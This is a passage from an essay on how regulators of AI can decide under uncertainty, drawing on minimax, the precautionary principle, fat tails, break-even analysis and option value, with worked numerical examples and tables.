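They summarised robust policies as more aggressive "in most (but not all) cases". To give an intuition for the forceful results, they describe an economy that a central bank would dread, one that is unstable by itself and hardly responds to interest rates. A strong rule limits the damage there, but it causes needless volatility if the original model was about right. Onatski and Williams later suggested that the aggressiveness of robust rules probably came from overemphasising uncertainty about slow movements in the economy. If so, the persistence argument may explain some of the aggressiveness that seemed to come from planning for the worst.

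### Barlevy's correction

Barlevy tested the idea that minimax favours force by applying it to Brainard's own problem. The regulator knows that the effect of each unit of strictness lies somewhere between a lowest and a highest value, but has no probabilities for the values in between. The loss is always largest at one of the two ends. Either the rule is as weak as it could be and leaves too much risk, or it is as strong as it could be and removes too much. If one of these misses is larger than the other, the regulator can reduce its worst case by adjusting the rule. It should stop when the two are equal:

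*x* − (lowest effect) × *r* = (highest effect) × *r* − *x*

If every possible effect is positive, solving for *r* gives *x* divided by the midpoint of the possible effects. If the effect could be negative, *r* is zero. The table applies this to *x* = 10, for a regulator whose best estimate of the effect is 2 and who would therefore choose *r* = 5 if certain.

| Possible effect per unit | Minimax strictness | Largest possible miss |
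|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 2.5 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 4.44 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 to 3 | 6.45 | 9.35 |
| −0.1 to 3 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the range extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, and the regulator ignores its doubt. (Brainard's formula gave 4 when the effect was equally likely to be 1 or 3.) In the second, the rule's effect could fall short of the estimate by more than it could exceed it, so the regulator makes the rule stricter. In the third, the reverse is true, and the regulator makes the rule weaker. All three regulators use the same worst-case method, so the method can't be what makes a response forceful.

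The answer in the last row is zero because doing nothing misses by exactly 10, while a rule of any strictness could miss by more if it might backfire even slightly. In the earlier example of a compute threshold that might remove 2 units of risk or add 1, Brainard's formula still gave a weak rule, but a regulator using minimax would set no threshold.

This depends on the status quo being equally bad whether or not the rule works. Suppose instead that there are two possible models. In the first, unwanted risk starts at 14 and each unit of strictness removes 2. In the second, unwanted risk starts at 6 and the rule backfires, so each unit adds 1. Minimax then gives a strictness of 2.67, with a worst miss of 8.67, compared with 14 for doing nothing. An official who opposes a rule because it might backfire should therefore also say how much risk there would be without the rule if the model in which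 it backfires is correct.

### Why asymmetry decides the direction

Barlevy concludes that whether doubt argues for a stronger or weaker response depends on *asymmetry*, meaning that doubt does more damage on one side of the decision than on the other. In Brainard's problem, only acting exposes the policymaker to doubt, which favours restraint. When the doubt is about how persistent the problem is, the exposure comes from whatever part of it is left uncorrected, which favours a stronger response. Under minimax, the answer also depends on which end of the range lies further from the best estimate.

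In his version of Sargent's problem, the choice between averages and worst cases can matter less than this. Each year's risk is some fraction of last year's plus a new shock. The regulator sees last year's risk and has to commit to offsetting a fixed share of it. If it knew that the fraction was 0.7, it would offset 70%. If the fraction could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, a minimax regulator would offset about 77%, because errors last longer and do more damage when the fraction is high. A regulator that gave 0.5 and 0.9 equal probability and minimised its average loss would offset about 82%, so planning for the worst case leads to a slightly milder response here.

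In the problem based on Giannoni's work, the central bank has two goals, and "aggressive" becomes ambiguous. The bank doesn't know how much output it must give up to bring inflation down. In the worst case, it must give up a great deal, so it protects output more and tolerates more inflation. An AI regulator is in the same position if it wants both less misuse and more useful products but doesn't know how many products it must give up for each reduction in misuse. In its worst case, it must give up many, so minimax would lead it to accept more misuse. That is a restrained response, although economists call the corresponding monetary policy aggressive.

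Barlevy argues that if a central bank estimates the range of a policy's possible effects from past data, the range should usually be about as wide on one side as on the other, and minimax then leaves the policy unchanged. AI regulators have little past data and must rely on judgement, so their range may be lopsided. A pre-release test could fall far short of expectations if developers learn to pass it without making their models safer, and it is harder to see how it could do far better than expected. That argues for a stricter test. A licensing system could prove much stronger than its designers intended if it drives most small developers out of the market, which argues for a milder system. Two regulators with the same attitude to risk could therefore be right to reach opposite conclusions about different rules.

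### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Many economists reject minimax whether it favours a stronger or a weaker response. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims regards such methods as convenient shortcuts, not as an improvement on standard *Bayesian* decision theory, in which people act on subjective probabilities when they have no objective ones. According to Barlevy, Sims objects that minimax can violate the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a regulator that would prefer a licence to a ban whichever party wins the next election should prefer the licence before it knows the result.

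Defenders of minimax reply with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two lotteries offer the same prizes, but only one has known odds. Experiments since the 1960s have confirmed that most people choose the one with known odds, and that their choices don't fit any fixed probability for the other. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that such behaviour can be coherent. A person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she held several sets of probabilities and judged each option by the set under which it does worst on average.

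This defence shows that someone who uses minimax need not be confused, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to use it. Barlevy agrees, noting that Ellsberg's result does not confirm all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions. He sides with Charles Manski, who considers the appeal of the worst-case rule "a personal rather than normative matter". Temperament may be reason enough for a hiker, but an agency imposes its choice on other people and will have to give them a better reason.

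A more practical objection is that the answer depends on which models the regulator admits. Bellman's hiker knows that the road is one mile away, but a regulator isn't given a list of possible effects. If the range is 1 to 3, minimax gives a strictness of 5. Raising the upper end to 4 lowers the answer to 4, and lowering the bottom end to 0.5 raises it to 5.71. A company that wanted no rule would only have to persuade the regulator that a slight backfire was possible. Economists limit the list by starting from one main model and admitting only those close to it, or only those consistent with past data. Barnett and colleagues did something similar when they allowed a fatality rate of 10% as a worst case but not one of 100%. Regulators of frontier AI have much less evidence for ruling possibilities out.

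The last two rows of the table show a related problem, which Barlevy describes as the tail wagging the dog. When the lowest possible effect moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the recommended strictness drops from 6.45 to 0. If the effect is really 2, as the regulator thought all along, the strict rule would have given a loss of about 8. If the effect is −0.1, it would have given a loss of 113. Having no rule gives a loss of 100 in either case, so minimax favors it because its worst loss is smaller.

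The economist Lars Svensson objects more generally that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy answers that a policymaker without probabilities has no basis for calling a model unlikely. He is right about a policymaker who has none, but most regulators know a little more. An agency may not know whether the chance of a backfire is 5% or 20% and still be confident that it is below 90%.

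### Between the average and the worst case

Sims suggested a use for minimax that even a Bayesian can accept. The policymaker finds the minimax policy, works out which probabilities would make it the best policy on average, and asks whether those probabilities are believable. If the effect is either 1 or 3, the minimax strictness of 5 is also the best choice for a regulator who thinks there is a 75% chance that the rule is weak, a figure many officials could defend. If the effect is either −0.1 or 3, a regulator would have to be about 97% sure of the backfire for doing nothing to be best on average. Few regulators would be that sure, and the rest should pass some rule.

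Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, applied this test to four models used at the ECB. A central bank had reason to insure itself against relying on the wrong model, because a rule designed for one model sometimes made another unstable. Compared with weighting the models equally, minimax raised the average loss by roughly 1% for every 1% it cut from the worst loss, which it could cut by at most 7%. But justifying minimax required putting very heavy weight on the model whose economy was hardest to stabilise. Small mistakes in carrying out the policy also did more harm under minimax than under the Bayesian policy.

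They proposed a compromise in which the policymaker assigns probabilities but gives extra weight to the worst outcome. In the example with an effect of 1 or 3, a regulator might minimise a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst loss. With no weight on the worst loss, the best strictness is Brainard's 4. With a quarter of the weight on it, the best strictness is about 4.4, and with half or more it is 5. The regulator still has to choose the weight, but it can at least announce one weight and use it for every rule, and companies could then check whether it had done so.

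Leonard Savage offered a different compromise in 1951, called *minimax regret*. The policymaker works out how far each policy could fall short of the best result achievable in the same circumstances, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Suppose again that the effect is either −0.1 or 3. If the rule backfires, the regulator would have done best with no rule and a loss of 100, so its regret is the small amount the rule added to that loss. If the rule works, its regret is all the risk it could have removed but didn't. The two regrets are equal at a strictness of about 2.6, where each is about 5. Manski has used the method for choosing medical and social treatments, though according to Barlevy, nobody had applied it to macroeconomic policy by 2010. An AI regulator could use it to account for a possible backfire and still pass a moderate rule.

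## When do catastrophic stakes justify forceful precaution?

The regulators in the examples so far have tried to get close to a target and counted a miss on either side as a loss. An official who fears a catastrophe may instead aim to keep risk below a dangerous level, much as dam builders care less about the average height of the water than about the chance that a flood will top the wall. Uncertainty affects the best rule differently when this is the aim.

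### A ceiling instead of a target

Suppose that risk becomes dangerous when it is more than 8 units above the accepted level, and the regulator will tolerate at most a 5% chance of this. Strictness has drawbacks, so the regulator chooses the weakest rule that meets this condition. As before, *x* = 10 and *k* = 2. A regulator with full information needs a strictness of only 1, because 10 − 2 × 1 = 8.

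Now add an outside disturbance with variance *v* and doubt about the rule's effect with variance *s*². Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve. A normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of ending up more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the rule has to satisfy

*x* − *kr* + 1.645 × √(*v* + *r*²*s*²) ≤ 8

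The square root is the standard deviation of the outcome, and the safety margin is 1.645 times that. The table compares the weakest rule that satisfies the condition with the rule Brainard's formula gives for the same uncertainty.

| What the regulator is unsure of | Strictness that meets the ceiling | Strictness from Brainard's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 |
| Outside disturbance (standard deviation 2) | 2.65 | 5 |
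| The same disturbance, and the rule's effect (0.5) | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| The same disturbance, and the rule's effect (1) | 6.9 | 4 |
| The same disturbance, and the rule's effect (1.3) | None is enough | 3.5 |

Additive uncertainty made no difference to a regulator with a target, but it more than doubles the strictness required of a regulator with a ceiling, who needs a margin against a bad year. Uncertainty about the rule's effect makes Brainard's regulator, who has the target, less strict and the regulator with the ceiling stricter. If that effect has a standard deviation of 1, Brainard's regulator lowers strictness to 4, which would leave a 9% chance of breaking the ceiling, while the regulator with the ceiling has to raise it to 6.9.

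At 6.9, risk ends up on average almost 4 units below the level society had accepted, and the expected squared loss is about 67, compared with 24 at Brainard's 4. A regulator should choose 6.9 only if squared loss greatly understates the harm of crossing the ceiling.

In the last row, each additional unit of strictness eventually adds more to the safety margin than it takes off the average. As the rule gets stricter, the chance of breaking the ceiling falls towards 6.2%, which is the probability that the rule backfires and adds to the risk. No amount of strictness can bring that chance down to 5%. Even 5% is a generous tolerance for a catastrophe. If the regulator would accept only 1%, the rule with a standard deviation of 1 would fail too, because it has a 2.3% chance of backfiring.

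Making a tool more reliable works better than using it more forcefully. Halving a tool's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the necessary strictness from 6.9 to 3.1. Combining tools also helps. Two independent rules, each with a standard deviation of 1.3, can together meet the 5% ceiling at a strictness of 2.7 each, though neither could meet it alone. If a limit on computing power might drive developers abroad, a government can't make itself safe just by lowering the limit, but it might by combining a moderate limit with a test before release.

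### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known argument for acting on an unproven danger is the precautionary principle, of which Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions. The standard weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration doesn't specify how strong those measures should be.

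The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not mention costs, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. An even stronger version, which Kaivanto quotes from Blackwelder (2002), would forbid a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". In the example above, that would mean lowering the tolerated probability from 5% to zero. No rule in the table could then pass, because a normal distribution gives even very bad outcomes some probability.

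Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid precautions too, because precautions can also risk serious harm. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and an agency that keeps a drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe leaves some patients untreated. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it blocked a model that helps criminals break into computers but didn't ask how many security flaws defenders would have found with it.

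The objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting the risks it creates. Sunstein accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle and proposed a separate principle for catastrophes of unknown probability, under which governments would guard against the worst case while still considering the cost.

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. A 2019 publication by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, takes this position, which Kaivanto describes as the mirror image of the strongest form of precaution. He thinks the weak forms of both principles are compatible, since each only requires the regulator to take full account of the harm from wrongly allowing a technology and from wrongly blocking it. In his model, the regulator should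 block the technology if wrongly allowing it would be far worse, allow it if wrongly blocking it would be far worse, and keep watching it in between. If the science offers no way to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, the middle range disappears, and the regulator should avoid whichever error it expects to be worse.

### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues would restrict strong precaution to risks of what they call ruin. Most losses average out over time, so a company that loses money on one product can earn it back on the next. But nobody recovers from ruin, and anyone who keeps taking a small chance of it will eventually be ruined. If each new generation of AI systems carried a 1% chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would have just under a 50% chance of surviving 69 generations. Taleb and colleagues conclude that ordinary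 cost-benefit analysis does not apply to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They include genetically modified crops in this class but not nuclear power stations, because the damage from a nuclear accident stays fairly local.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk is the same each time and that people learn nothing from surviving. If the danger lies in a flaw that all the systems share, the first few generations may reveal most of it. The argument also applies to the risks of holding a technology back. A world without advanced AI faces some chance of a devastating pandemic every year, and those chances accumulate too. Taleb and colleagues give a good reason to treat irreversible harm differently from other harm, but they don't give a regulator a way to choose when both allowing and restricting a technology could lead to ruin.

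### Fat tails

In the ceiling example, the regulator knew the standard deviation of the disturbance. Suppose instead that it has only an estimate from four past years. Allowing for the error in the estimate turns the bell curve into a *Student-t* distribution, which looks similar in the middle but is *fat-tailed*, meaning that it gives more probability to extreme outcomes. The chance of a year more than 5 standard deviations worse than average rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 270.

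Weitzman (2009) built his *dismal theorem* on this effect in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Data from ordinary years reveal little about extreme ones, so some uncertainty about the tail always remains. The probability of a disaster therefore falls only slowly as its size increases, while the harm grows very fast because each further loss hurts more when people have less left. When probability times harm is added up over ever larger disasters, the total grows without limit. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, so in principle any sacrifice of present consumption would be justified to protect it.

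Weitzman, who did not take the infinity literally, made the result finite by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derived from what a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end. If a society values its survival at about 100 times a year's consumption per person, that minimum is 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth, and the choice can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

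Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One of them implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. Another concerns *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a value of 2, doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. In a simplified version of the theorem, the sum is infinite only if relative risk aversion exceeds one plus a measure of how thin the tail is. Nordhaus put that measure at roughly 3, using data on economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and other records. Risk aversion would then have to be at least 4, but Weitzman uses 2. Nordhaus also used ice cores to set an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of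 carbon dioxide.

Weitzman had anticipated part of this, arguing that an upper limit replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on where the analyst puts the limit. He later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

Nordhaus's data don't carry over to AI, which has no historical record comparable to ice cores, and he himself listed "robotic enslavement" among the tail events that deserve attention. But his point that Weitzman's theorem doesn't identify a policy still applies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they give no reason to choose one policy over another, however terrible they are. The last row of the table shows the same problem. A fat tail is a reason to look for rules that work in the worst cases, but it doesn't justify adopting an ineffective rule.

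### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that minimax is a reasonable form of precaution only when four conditions hold. He took three from John Rawls: the decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, which rules out stopping a project over far-fetched scenarios such as an alien invasion.

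Tokson considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for a worst-case rule, because its development is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions require more than this. Human extinction is clearly an outcome that people could hardly accept, but how realistic it is remains disputed. The conditions also require that people care little about the potential gains, which fits poorly with a technology that might cure diseases.

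### Can anyone estimate the risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can give a useful estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction through AI has happened before. Physicists have a theory that lets them work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory exists for AI.

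That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less.

Forecasters' track records can't settle whose estimate of a small risk of catastrophe is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible.

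Tokson replied on Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. That may overstate the agreement. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

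Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive that a regulator that based a rule on a 3% risk of extinction would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. But their policy advice doesn't follow. As one reader commented under their essay, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about something they consider impossible to estimate. And a test that accepts only policies worth having when the risk is negligible would rule out most insurance, since fire insurance is worth buying only if the house might burn.

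Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that the probabilities are unreliable. This is also Gardiner's first condition for planning for the worst, so their argument partly supports the approach they oppose. Tokson, by contrast, weakens his own case for a worst-case rule. He defends the rule because the risk is uncertain, but also argues that experts can estimate the risk step by step. The better their estimates, the less reason there is to ignore the probabilities and look only at the worst case.

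### How much risk could growth justify?

Whether people could do without the gains from AI depends on how large those gains are and what they consist of. The economist Charles Jones has tried to weigh them against the risk. In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth in consumption to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes. It should continue as long as

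value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ annual risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, judging by the values that government agencies use. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold is five times consumption, which is already exceeded, so society should not start. If the risk is 1%, the threshold is ten times, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life that highly.

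How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion. If it is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If it is 2, which many economists consider more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk. Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. In this version, the answer supports caution because people who are already well off gain little from being richer.

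The result changes when AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%. But if AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 29%. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and for someone alive today, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in a catastrophe.

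That last assumption is open to question. Jones acknowledges that many people think the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it to more than 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

A regulator also rarely has to choose between AI now and no AI ever, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. His assumptions allow a rough estimate of when a delay is worthwhile. If AI would halve the death rate, 0.5% of the population would die during a year's delay who would otherwise have survived. Leaving aside the lost growth, the delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. So a society that would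 accept a 29% risk if it had to choose once and for all should still wait a year if that would lower the risk to 28%.

### Break-even analysis

A regulator can often avoid estimating the total risk by using *break-even analysis*, which means calculating how much good a measure would have to do to be worth its cost. Suppose a security requirement for AI companies costs $10 billion and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. $10 billion divided by $10 trillion is 0.001, so the requirement has to cut the probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. Officials can then discuss whether it is likely to do that, without first agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is.

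The total risk limits how much risk a measure can remove. If the chance of the catastrophe were 3%, like the AI experts' median for extinction, the requirement would have to remove a thirtieth of it to be justified. If the chance were 0.38%, like the forecasters' median, it would have to remove about a quarter. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight could therefore both support a measure that cuts the risk by a third, but only the one with the higher estimate would support a measure that cuts it by a tenth.

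The cost has to include the benefits people go without. If the requirement also delayed useful products worth $90 billion, it would have to reduce the probability by a full percentage point. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, raises this kind of cost as an objection to the hundreds of AI bills that US state and local lawmakers had proposed in two years. Any risk the requirement adds elsewhere counts too. If it cuts the probability by 0.15 points at home but raises it by 0.1 points abroad, the net cut is 0.05 points, which is half of what it needs even without the cost of those delays.

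Break-even analysis works less well for extinction. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion measure would then break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by about 1 in 340,000. No one can tell whether a security requirement achieves that, and supporters of almost any proposal could claim that theirs does. The method is most useful when it produces a number that specialists can sensibly argue about.

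Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis for AI rules, partly because standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly when the harm could be close to existential. They also consider the precautionary principle, and conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution. They would combine caution with a standard measure of regulatory risk, of the kind environmental regulators use, better qualitative reasoning, and a willingness to revise the rules as evidence arrives. Their reason for caution, the size of the possible harm, supports taking some action, but a regulator also has to know what each measure costs and how much risk it removes before deciding how strict to be.

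Jones's later paper shows how much the answer depends on how well spending reduces the risk. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which money could remove, and ignores future generations. Removing that half would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP to people alive today. If spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years. If spending worked only a fifth as well, it would be best to spend nothing.

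Across Jones's 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that Jones had to choose the 0% to 2% range of risks himself. But Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The case for spending more depends on having measures that work, but not on infinite losses or special concern for the distant future.

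## Should a regulator wait for more evidence?

A regulator that can't tell whether a measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks may do better to find out more first. But "waiting for evidence" can mean opposite policies. The regulator can hold off on making a rule, which lets companies release their systems in the meantime, or it can make a rule now that requires companies to wait. The wiser choice depends on what people would learn during the delay and which mistakes they could still undo afterwards.

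### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described it in 1974 for irreversible projects, such as destroying a natural area. A government that is unsure about a dam can still build it next year, but it can't bring back the valley after flooding it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

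Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, with a 20% chance of harm (these numbers are again invented). Nobody can withdraw it after deployment. Deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe technology by 2, to 8, because people go without it during that time. If the regulator learns within the year whether the technology is safe, it approves it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If the regulator learns nothing, it faces the same risk as before for a smaller benefit, and waiting is worth 6.4 − 6 = 0.4. Waiting is therefore better than deploying now only if the chance of learning whether the technology is safe is above about 27%. A government that pauses a technology should be able to say what it expects to learn and how.

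Some harms appear only when a technology is used. The regulator could then allow a trial in a tenth of the possible uses and, if it reveals no harm, allow the rest a year later. A safe technology yields a benefit of 1 from the trial and 7.2 from the remaining uses, while a harmful one causes a loss of 3, so the trial has an expected value of 5.96. But if even a trial can trigger the full harm, as the release of a self-spreading program might, the expected value drops to 0.56. Such a trial is worse than full deployment because it delays most of the benefit without reducing the harm.

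| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere now | 2 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges | 6.4 |
| Wait, and nothing emerges | 0.4 |
| Trial in a tenth of uses, with a tenth of the harm | 5.96 |
| Trial in a tenth of uses, with the full harm | 0.56 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw after 3 units of damage | 7.4 |

In the last row, unlike the earlier ones, the regulator can withdraw the technology. If a harmful product does 3 units of damage before the regulator withdraws it, deploying now is better than waiting, even when waiting is certain to reveal whether the product is harmful. Waiting is better only if that damage would exceed 8 units.

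A rule that is hard to repeal is irreversible too. Suppose the year of waiting is a moratorium, and there is an even chance that lawmakers will leave it in place after the technology has proved safe. The wait is then worth 3.2 instead of 6.4. If that chance is above about 69%, deploying the technology at once would be better.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, warns that regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect. One of its examples is a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. An expiry date would make a moratorium easier to end, but it could also end one that was still needed.

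### How fast should a risky technology spread?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster strikes at an unknown date and some of the industries using it can't switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

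The model assumes that people learn simply by watching time pass. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, regardless of how many industries use it. The damage from a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits and grows with its capabilities. Society cares only about the average outcome, so any caution in the model comes from irreversibility and not from a dislike of risk. An industry should switch when

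extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if unable to switch back

If every industry could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and all of them should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows what share of industries should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened yet.

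| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident. Surprisingly, after the first decades, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly than a slower-growing one. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Another is that when a technology grows almost as fast as society discounts the future (assumed to be 4% a year), most of its value is far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it.

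This result depends on the assumption that the damage exceeds the benefits. When Acemoglu and Lensman relaxed it, they found that faster growth could justify faster adoption. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs. The 40 or 60 years are therefore not a forecast of how long AI should take to spread.

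Actual adoption has been much faster. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In the model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-made disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for a democracy.

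A tax set separately for each industry could correct both problems, but the regulator would have to know how much damage each industry might do. With less information, it could bar the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, in their model, some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation.

### Learning from use

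Their case for delay depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger no matter how little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) examined what happens without that assumption. The paper is partly a response to a 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols.

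Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first that a technology is harmful rises with use, from zero with no use to 100% with full use. Suppose each year of full use is worth 10 if the technology is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the second year counts for 90% as much as the first. A regulator that could not learn from use should refuse the technology if the chance of harm were above 25%. If it could learn from a year of full use and then withdraw a harmful technology, it should accept a chance of up to 39%. Above 25%, it would expect a loss in the first year, but the expected benefit of continuing to use a safe technology in the second would make up for it.

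If the regulator can't withdraw the technology, it should often allow partial use. It should allow about 69% of uses in the first year if the chance of harm is 20%, and about 42% if the chance is 28%. A regulator with no way of learning more would allow all uses at 20% and none at 28%.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how first-period adoption changes when the regulator can learn.

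| How the regulator learns | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster adoption | Slower if it would otherwise approve, and possibly faster if it would otherwise refuse |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if it would otherwise approve, and no change if it would otherwise refuse |

Laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as building materials. They are less informative when a product's effects depend on how people respond. For instance, generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn, and a short test would miss the later benefit. Gans adds that a government that invests in limiting harm, for example by strengthening cybersecurity, has less need to learn from real-world use because each mistake does less damage.

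Gans's model assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. That is reasonable for the harms Gans mainly considers, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but not for a technology whose first release could cause a catastrophe. If one public copy of an AI system's weights can do most of the damage, limiting use does little to prevent it.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also assumes that harm becomes visible only through use, and finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. A company that expects to pay has a reason to consider the risk from the start. However, the worst harm in this model is at most twice the value of one step of technical progress, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Another difficulty, Bengio and colleagues point out, is that AI-related harms can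 be hard to trace to a particular design choice.

### Using a rule as an experiment

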